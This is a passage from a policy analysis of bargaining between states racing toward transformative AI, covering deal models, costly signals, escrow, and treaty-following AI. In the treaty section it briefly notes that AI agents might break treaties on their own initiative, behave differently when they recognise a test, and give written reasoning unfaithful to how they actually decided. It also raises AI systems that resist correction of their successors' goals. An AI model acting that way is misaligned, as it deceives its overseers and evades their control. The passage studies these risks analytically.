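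Whether A and B accept the deal depends on how many discoveries B is behind. In one example, research has a 40% chance of producing a discovery each round, and each discovery has a 10% chance of being the transformative one. The winner gets 1 a round and the loser loses 4. If B is one discovery behind, it would rather race. If it is two behind, both accept the deal. If it is three or more behind, A no longer fears B enough to share. Under the deal, the chance of reaching transformative AI is 4% a round, so the arrangement would last 25 rounds on average.

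If the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1, this deal becomes impossible at any gap. B would willingly leave the race to A, but A now has too little to lose for sharing to be worthwhile. A better second prize helps in some race models, but here the leader must be worried enough about losing to share. In other versions, B drops out without payment once it is far enough behind. If ordinary AI discoveries are valuable enough, both states race whatever the gap.

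The model also explains why cash can fail. If A pays B to stop, A keeps advancing while B stands still. Eventually B falls so far behind that it would no longer bother to race, and A can stop paying. B expects this, so it plans to restart before then. A expects that and stops paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so the deal fails from the start. A single large payment fails too, because B can take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology, by contrast, preserves B's threat to resume the race, as *The IAEA Solution* points out. Cash does work for some parameter values, including a few for which sharing knowledge doesn't.

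Stafford and Trager find that a deal is still possible for some parameter values when A can't see whether B is researching, or when B can't see A's discoveries. They don't test both kinds of secrecy together.

Governments would have trouble measuring knowledge in units, though Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date. A bigger limitation is that the model stops when A reaches transformative AI. A doesn't share that discovery, and B's threat to race is then worthless. The model also leaves out war and sabotage, which B might consider as A got close.

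### Deals made before anyone knows who will win

A state that knows it will win has little reason to buy out its rival. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) recommends considering a deal while both sides are still unsure which will win. Its example resembles an agreement between two homeowners to insure each other against fire, made before either house burns.

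Suppose the United States and China each have a 50% chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. The winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each state's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so it values every tenfold increase equally. Winning gives a utility of 4 and losing gives 0, so the gamble has an expected utility of 2, the same as 100 units for certain. An even split would give each state 5,000 units, for a utility of about 3.7. Either state would prefer any share above 1% to the gamble.

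If the United States has a chance p of winning, these are the smallest certain amounts that each side would accept:

- United States: 10^(4p)
- China: 10^(4(1 − p))

The surplus is what remains of the 10,000 units after both sides have received these amounts. It is 98% of the total at even odds, 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and 9% when it has a 99% chance. There is always some deal that both prefer, but at 99% the favourite will accept no less than about 91% of the total. Both accept an even split if each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%.

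These results depend heavily on how much the states dislike risk:

| How each state values resources | What the even gamble is worth, in certain units | Odds at which both accept an even split |
|---|---|---|
| By their logarithm | 100 | 8% to 92% |
| By their square root | 2,550 | 30% to 70% |
| In proportion to the amount | 5,000 | Only 50%, and neither gains |

A state that valued each additional unit of resources equally would gain nothing from this kind of insurance, but it could still gain by avoiding waste. If racing destroyed a fifth of the resources, each state would expect about 4,000 units from the race and would prefer any deal that gave it more.

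The example also assumes that losing is extremely bad. Suppose instead that the loser kept 1,000 units and the winner got 9,000, perhaps because the loser's nuclear weapons protected it. With logarithmic utility, an even chance of winning would be worth the same to each side as a guaranteed 3,000 units, and both would accept an even split only if each had between about a 27% and a 73% chance of winning. Rivals who expect to survive losing therefore have less reason to agree to a split.

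Forethought assumes that the two sides agree on the odds, but governments in a race may each expect to win. If each puts its own chance at 80%, each demands about 1,585 units, leaving about 6,830 to divide. If each puts it at 90%, only about 2,040 remain. No deal is possible if both put it above about 92%. That threshold falls to about 70% with square-root utility and to 50% with proportional utility.

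Waiting for better information also shrinks the surplus on average. Suppose the United States has an 80% chance of winning, and news next year will move this to either 65% or 95%, with equal probability. The surplus is about 8,410 units now. It will be 9,580 if the chance falls to 65% and 3,690 if it rises to 95%, for an average of about 6,630.

The favourite, here the United States, may still want to wait. If the two states always split the surplus evenly, it would get about 5,790 units today, while waiting would be as good for it as a certain 6,500. But to avoid the risk of waiting, China would accept a deal today that gave the United States up to about 7,020. Any deal today that gives the United States between 6,500 and 7,020 units is therefore better for both than waiting.

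Learning who is ahead can also reduce danger. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024) notes that a state that discovers it is far behind may drop out of the race, so neither side has to cut corners on safety. But the state that drops out gets much less than an early deal would have given it.

Governments that sign early may also regret it because they misunderstood what they were trading. Forethought cites Russia in the 1990s, where the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. A government that doubted the importance of AI could likewise give up its country's future share for too little.

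### Whether anything can pay for the ability to resist

Once B has given up its programme, A may become strong enough to take back whatever it paid. B needs some power of its own to keep money, technology or territory, so critics of such trades can argue that no payment compensates B for losing the ability to resist.

Ukraine's experience supports this argument. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory and received security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022. Ukraine may have given up less than it seems, because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes. But other governments are likely to remember the result.

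However, B might lose its ability to resist even without a deal. In Forethought's example, suppose an agreement gives B 5,000 units if A keeps its word and 1 if it doesn't. If B has an even chance of winning the race, it should accept only if it thinks A is at least 54% likely to keep its word. If B has just a 20% chance of winning, that threshold falls to 22%. The objection is therefore much weaker for a state that will probably lose the race anyway than for one that could still win.

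A could also compensate B by making it more secure, either by limiting A's own missile defences or by sharing defensive technology as B slowed its AI work. B would then give up the lead in AI but keep the means to retaliate. This depends on nuclear forces remaining effective against advanced AI, as Fearon expects. If AI could disable them, B's own AI programme might be its only protection, and B would have good reason to refuse any offer to give it up.

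B might still accept payment for partial restraint. It could cap its largest training runs but keep its researchers, data centres and smaller models, so that it could resume those runs within months if A cheated. A would get less restraint for its money, and would have to keep paying for as long as it wanted B to hold back.

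## Making a division hold after power has shifted

Any agreement between two rivals to divide the advantages of AI raises the question of whether a state that could break it without penalty would still keep it. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival even if AI made that easy, a policy they call restraint. They argue that restraint serves American interests because a preventive war with a near-equal would do great harm to the United States even if it won. They also point out that American planners sometimes designed their Cold War nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war.

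A private promise achieves little, since a state that planned to break it would make the same promise. The United States would have to do something that would hurt it more if it were lying, or give up the ability to attack.

### Four ways to pay for credibility

In political science, a costly signal is an action whose cost makes a claim believable. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) sorts these signals by when the state incurs the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost.

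| Kind of cost | When the state pays | Effect of its later conduct | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | It pays only if it breaks its word | A public pledge that voters or allies would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk | Now | None | Building an inspection centre for the rival's experts |
| Installment | Later | None | Running that centre every year |
| Reducible | Now | It recovers the cost if it keeps its word | A deposit that another country holds |

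Patell and Guest show that sunk costs can't distinguish a restrained state from an aggressive one. Suppose A would lose 1 in a war started by B, and a dominant A could take a further 5 from B. Only an aggressive A wants that 5. B will attack unless A pays a sunk cost. A restrained A would pay up to 1 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would pay up to 6, because it avoids the war and then collects the 5. An aggressive A would therefore match any payment a restrained A would make, so B learns nothing from it.

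Mobilising troops can make a threat more believable because a state that doesn't want to fight has less reason to pay for mobilisation. Reassuring a rival is different because the worse a state's intentions are, the more it gains by being believed.

Installment costs fail for the same reason, since A incurs them whatever it does later. Quek adds that if A can stop incurring them, it needs some way to guarantee that it won't, so a promise to continue can itself create a commitment problem.

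Tying hands and reducible costs are more promising because A loses something by breaking its word. If it would lose more than 5, even an aggressive A does better by keeping the agreement, so B no longer needs to know which kind of state it faces. In Patell and Guest's models, the two kinds of state behave differently only if the aggressive one is so afraid of being overtaken that it would rather fight now than make a promise it would have to keep. A rival facing a possible decisive strategic advantage (DSA) needs commitment more than signalling. Scholars often confused the two until Fearon separated them in 1997, as Martin (2010) notes in *International Institutions*.

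The penalty from a loss of reputation is unlikely to be as large as 5. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments could do little to punish a state with a DSA. Patell and Guest think that reputation would still deter a country somewhat, since it might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but they doubt that this would be enough by itself.

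In experiments, Quek found that all four kinds of signal made a state more credible when the costs were high, but only reducible costs did so when the costs were low. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) tested sunk costs and tying hands on members of the Israeli parliament. Both worked, but their effect depended on each politician's general views on foreign policy. That experiment was about resolve, not reassurance, so it provides little evidence on whether a rival would believe in a state's restraint. But it suggests that two leaders in Beijing could see the same American gesture and draw different conclusions.

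### When power and intentions change

A penalty that would hurt the United States today may not hurt it after AI has made it far richer and stronger. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem. They pair it with the type-shift problem, in which a state's intentions change. New leaders may take office, or the same leaders may become more ambitious once domination is within reach.

The type-shift problem can cause war even if B completely trusts A's present government. Suppose that, compared with peace, B would lose 1 unit from war and 10 from domination by A. B then prefers peace only if it thinks the chance of A turning aggressive is below 10%. If A holds five elections before it becomes dominant, and each has a 5% chance of producing an aggressive government that stays in power, the total chance is about 23%, so B attacks. If B would lose 4 units from war instead, it would tolerate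 a chance of up to 40%.

A penalty large enough to deter the most aggressive government A might ever have would avoid this problem, because it would work no matter who was in charge. Measures that rely on the good character of present leaders can't avoid it, so one of Patell and Guest's suggestions, appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, is weak.

They also suggest giving Congress more say over the use of force, which would make it harder for one president to act alone. Such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involves members of the armed forces and lasts more than a week, but an AI-enabled first strike might involve no soldiers and end within hours. The president can also delay telling Congress about covert operations. And if the United States suddenly tightened its rules for secret weapons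 designed by AI, rivals might conclude that it was about to acquire such weapons.

### Deposits in escrow

An escrow is a deposit that a third party holds until the parties have met their obligations. The United States could place money or other assets in escrow and lose them if it threatened a rival's survival. The deposit is a reducible cost, and in principle the states could make it as large as they liked.

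The states first have to settle when A gets the deposit back. If the date is fixed, an aggressive A can wait until then and attack the next day. The states could instead return the deposit several years after A's AI reaches some agreed level, which would give B time to catch up or negotiate.

They would also have to decide how much A must deposit, a question Patell and Guest raise. In the running example, the stake is worth 10. If A has promised B half and later gains a DSA, it can take B's 5 without loss, so its deposit must be worth more than 5, the value of the share A keeps.

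Growth makes this harder. Suppose A deposits assets worth 5% of its yearly output, and their value stays the same while AI makes A's economy grow by 30% a year. After ten years, A's output is 13.8 times as large and the deposit is worth about 0.4% of it. To keep the deposit at 5%, A would have to add about 1.2% of its output every year. A could stop paying once it no longer feared B, but stopping too early would warn B while B could still act. The yearly payments might therefore be more useful as a warning system than as a penalty.

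A could deposit something that AI won't make more abundant, such as treasured historical artefacts. But a government willing to dominate the world would probably not change its mind to get them back.

Patell and Guest prefer chips as the deposit. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country over which it has little control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. The chips would never have to be returned, so the United States would have no return date to wait for. But the deposit could become less important over time. If A's total compute grew 3.3-fold a year, the recent rate for the world, and A kept all its new chips at home, a deposit of half its chips would fall to under 5% of the total in two years. A would also have to trust the host not to copy the models running there.

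Finally, a dominant A might take the deposit back by force. If A had an even chance of succeeding, the deposit would need to be worth more than 10, the value of the entire stake. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the deposit at the first sign of an attack on B. A would then have to strike B and the host at the same time, which is harder than striking B alone.

### Weapons with built-in limits

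A state could also try to make aggression physically impossible. In the 1980s Eric Drexler proposed "active shields", weapons that work only for defence. For example, a missile might fire only after its sensors confirmed an enemy attack.

B would have to check that the limits were real, that A couldn't remove them and that A had no other weapons capable of a first strike. A country with an existing arsenal would find this last condition very hard to meet. Either side could also try to fool the sensors. A could fake an attack on itself to unlock the weapons, and B could disguise a real attack to keep them locked. In negotiations, each side would have reason to argue for the test that it secretly knew how to fool.

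Simpler limits may be more reliable. A missile that disables itself over B's territory needs to detect only its location, not who started a war. Nuclear weapons already carry locks against unauthorised use, which suggests that governments can make such devices work. But those locks are meant to stop rogue officers and don't constrain the government, which holds the codes. Patell and Guest add that even imperfect shields could help if they made a first strike likely to fail while leaving defence effective.

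Automatic degradation would punish A instead of blocking the attack. If a system detected a first strike by A, it might cut the power to A's military data centres or lock its weapons. Similarly, under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, if a participant reported a serious violation, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

A false alarm could leave A defenceless, so B would have good reason to fake evidence of an attack. A manual override would protect A from false alarms but would also let a dominant A escape the penalty. The more severe the penalty, the more certain A would want to be that nobody could trigger it by deception.

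Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept escrow, active shields or automatic degradation today, and they don't claim it should. They describe these devices as options for a future in which the danger of preventive war looks much greater.

### AI systems that refuse to break a treaty

A government that relies on AI systems to run its armed forces and economy could choose systems that refuse to help it break its promises. In *Law-Following AI 3*, O'Keefe illustrates the problem with ordinary obedient systems by imagining two AI companies that agree to split their future profits. One company's AI agent could secretly earn money and send it straight to its shareholders before the other company could claim its half.

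He suggests that both companies use only agents that follow the law and instruct them to treat the agreement as binding. A neutral inspector would check the agents and keep what it learned confidential. Neither company could use AI to help its case in a dispute unless the other had equal access to the same technology.

Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, extend the idea to states. Their agents would obey a government's instructions except where doing so would violate a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent might work through these steps in writing:

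1. Identify any clause that the goal or plan could violate.
2. Work out what that clause means in the circumstances, consulting rulings by the treaty's arbitrators if necessary.
3. Estimate how likely the action is to be a violation.
4. Refuse if that likelihood is higher than the treaty allows.

AI agents designed to follow treaties could make treaties more reliable than they are now. A soldier may refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it, but an AI agent loyal only to its government would do neither. It might even violate a treaty without being ordered to, if it judged that this would help its government. Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that treaty-following agents would remove this danger and that states could use fewer and less intrusive human inspections to check compliance.

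It may be easier to get an AI agent to understand a treaty than to be sure it will obey. Organisers of an experiment anonymously submitted AI-written arguments to the 2025 Jessup competition, in which law students argue an imaginary international case, and the arguments received average to superior scores. But tests may not show whether an agent will obey, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. A model's written reasoning may also not be how it reached its answer. When the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis asked models how to identify unwritten rules of international law, the models described the correct method but had instead done a general search that included reports by non-profit groups.

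Even a perfectly obedient agent would reassure B only if B knew that A was using it. A could cheaply remove the agent's refusals, or run an unrestricted model in a secret data centre. It could also send forbidden tasks to a government department that the treaty didn't cover. Hardware-enabled guarantees might help with declared chips but wouldn't reveal hidden ones.

Patell and Guest also point out that an AI system that refuses to design weapons might still discover a material or manufacturing method that A's engineers could use to build them. To prevent this, the states would have to restrict ordinary scientific research too, and would lose much of AI's value.

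A more modest proposal is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how developers want their systems to behave. The United States could require a public process for changing these documents. This wouldn't stop a determined government from removing the principle, but it would make the removal visible and politically awkward.

### Limits that survive into successor systems

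AI systems already help build their replacements, so a limit on today's system protects B only if the next one has it too. Patell and Guest consider a rule that each system must refuse to help develop any successor that lacks the same limits. If the rule had a 95% chance of lasting through each new generation, it would have about a 60% chance of lasting through ten. Developers could also build a successor without the restricted system's help, though more slowly.

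The rule has a serious drawback even if it works. AI safety researchers generally want people to be able to correct a system whose goals turn out to be wrong. A system that protects its successors' goals from its own government might also protect a mistake in those goals. The same technology could let a government make harmful principles permanent. A and B would have to weigh B's added security against the danger that neither could repair the system later.

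### Balanced growth and joint enforcement

The devices so far are meant to restrain a state that has already become dominant. Forethought suggests that rivals could instead keep either side from becoming dominant by agreeing on a ratio of resources and capabilities and maintaining it as both grow. If one side grew too fast, the other would retaliate while the gap was still small.

A division can hold after power has shifted if each side can see what the other has, no single violation is decisive and both care enough about the future. In the running example, A and B each receive 0.5 a year, which is worth 5 in total at a discount factor of 0.9, and war costs each side 1. Suppose A cheats this year and attacks next year with a chance p of winning. It gets 0.5 now and 0.9 × (10p − 1) later, which is more than 5 only if p is above 0.6. A therefore keeps the agreement as long as one round of cheating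 can't raise its chance of winning from 50% to more than 60%.

Slow cheating would be fairly easy to handle because inspectors would have time to notice it. If both sides had agreed to grow by 30% a year and A secretly grew by 40%, A would be 8% ahead after one year and 25% ahead after three. But a secret algorithm that tripled what A could do with each chip would give inspectors almost no time. Forethought warns that a state could secretly develop the technologies it needs to break away.

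Rivals could also make shorter agreements. An initial deal might cover only resources that will be useful within 20 years, with a commitment to negotiate again before it ends. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its members didn't know what Antarctica's resources would be worth. With AI, however, a state that had pulled ahead by the time of the review would demand better terms. Both sides could foresee this and start racing before the deal expired, which might end the agreement early.

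AI might let states make firmer commitments than human leaders can. A could have an AI system retaliate in proportion to each violation by B, even when A's leaders would rather not. It could also install a system that damaged A's own assets if A broke the deal. DiGiovanni suggests that AI systems could make partial commitments early and complete them later, for instance by training a successor with fixed rules for bargaining. But his model assumes that each side can prove its commitments to the other, and B would doubt that A could prove what a machine in A's territory was committed to do.

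Forethought's most ambitious proposal is for the United States and China to build an enforcer together, a military force controlled by AI systems that would uphold the treaty. Historically, whoever captured such a force would have gained enormous power. Forethought argues that both sides could help design the AI systems and check that nobody had tampered with them. However, an enforcer strong enough to stop a dominant A would itself have a decisive advantage. The two states would depend completely on the enforcer instead of on each other's goodwill. They would also have to agree on compromise objectives for it, as with any shared system.

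These arrangements depend on two abilities that states don't yet have. Some need each state to observe the other's capabilities, and some need AI systems that reliably do what their designers intended:

| Arrangement | What the rival must be able to observe | Need for reliably aligned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Escrow | The deposit and any attempt to recover it | Low |
| Defence-only weapons | The whole arsenal | High if AI decides whether an attack has happened, low for location limits |
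| Automatic degradation | The trigger and any replacement systems | High if AI judges the evidence |
| Treaty-following AI | Every powerful system in use | High |
| Balanced growth | Both sides' total capabilities | Low |
| Staged renegotiation | Capabilities throughout each stage | Low |
| Self-binding AI | How the device will really behave | High |
| Joint enforcer | Any hidden force that could defeat it | Very high |

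Observation matters for every arrangement in the table, so better verification would help whichever one the states chose. Better alignment without verification would help much less, because A could own a system that perfectly obeyed the treaty and use a different one. Forethought is more hopeful than not that some combination could work, but warns that leaders may find the AI-based methods too strange to rely on.

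### Whether partial reassurance is enough

Patell and Guest don't think B needs complete reassurance in realistic cases. B may doubt that AI can provide a DSA, that the United States will get one or that it would use one to destroy B. Suppose B puts these chances at 50%, 70% and 60%, each assuming the ones before it, which makes the overall chance of disaster 21%. With the earlier costs of 1 for war and 10 for domination, B attacks if the overall chance is above 10%. If diplomacy, new laws and a modest deposit reduced the chance that the United States would use a DSA to destroy B from 60% to 25%, the overall chance would fall to just under 9% and B would not attack. If B were certain that the United States would gain a DSA, the same measures would leave a 25% chance of disaster, and B would attack.

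B might also need reassurance for only a few years. If it expected to catch up, a deposit with a late return date could protect it until then.

This is a good answer to the claim that restraint is hopeless because no promise could bind a state with a DSA, but it does less to solve the ordinary commitment problem. The stronger state can keep its promise not to threaten B's survival and still demand most of the income, disputed territory or control of a joint project. In the earlier example, A's chance of winning rose to 0.95, and B expected to get 1.5 out of a later stake of 10. Powell's condition for war was met because B would lose most of its share, even though nobody had threatened B's survival. A pledge of restraint would prevent that war only if B cared much more about surviving than about its share.

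Escrow can help more with the ordinary problem than with the extreme case. Suppose again that A has promised B half of a stake worth 10. If A's chance of winning rises only to 0.7, war is worth 6 to A, so a deposit worth slightly more than 1 is enough to make A keep its promise. B would also be strong enough to help defend the deposit. With a DSA, the deposit has to be worth more than 5, and there may be nobody left who can withhold it from A.

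Partial reassurance also depends on doubts that may not last. If a military demonstration convinced B that a DSA was possible and that the United States would soon have one, the 9% in the example would rise to 25%. B would then want to attack and would have less time to look for an alternative.
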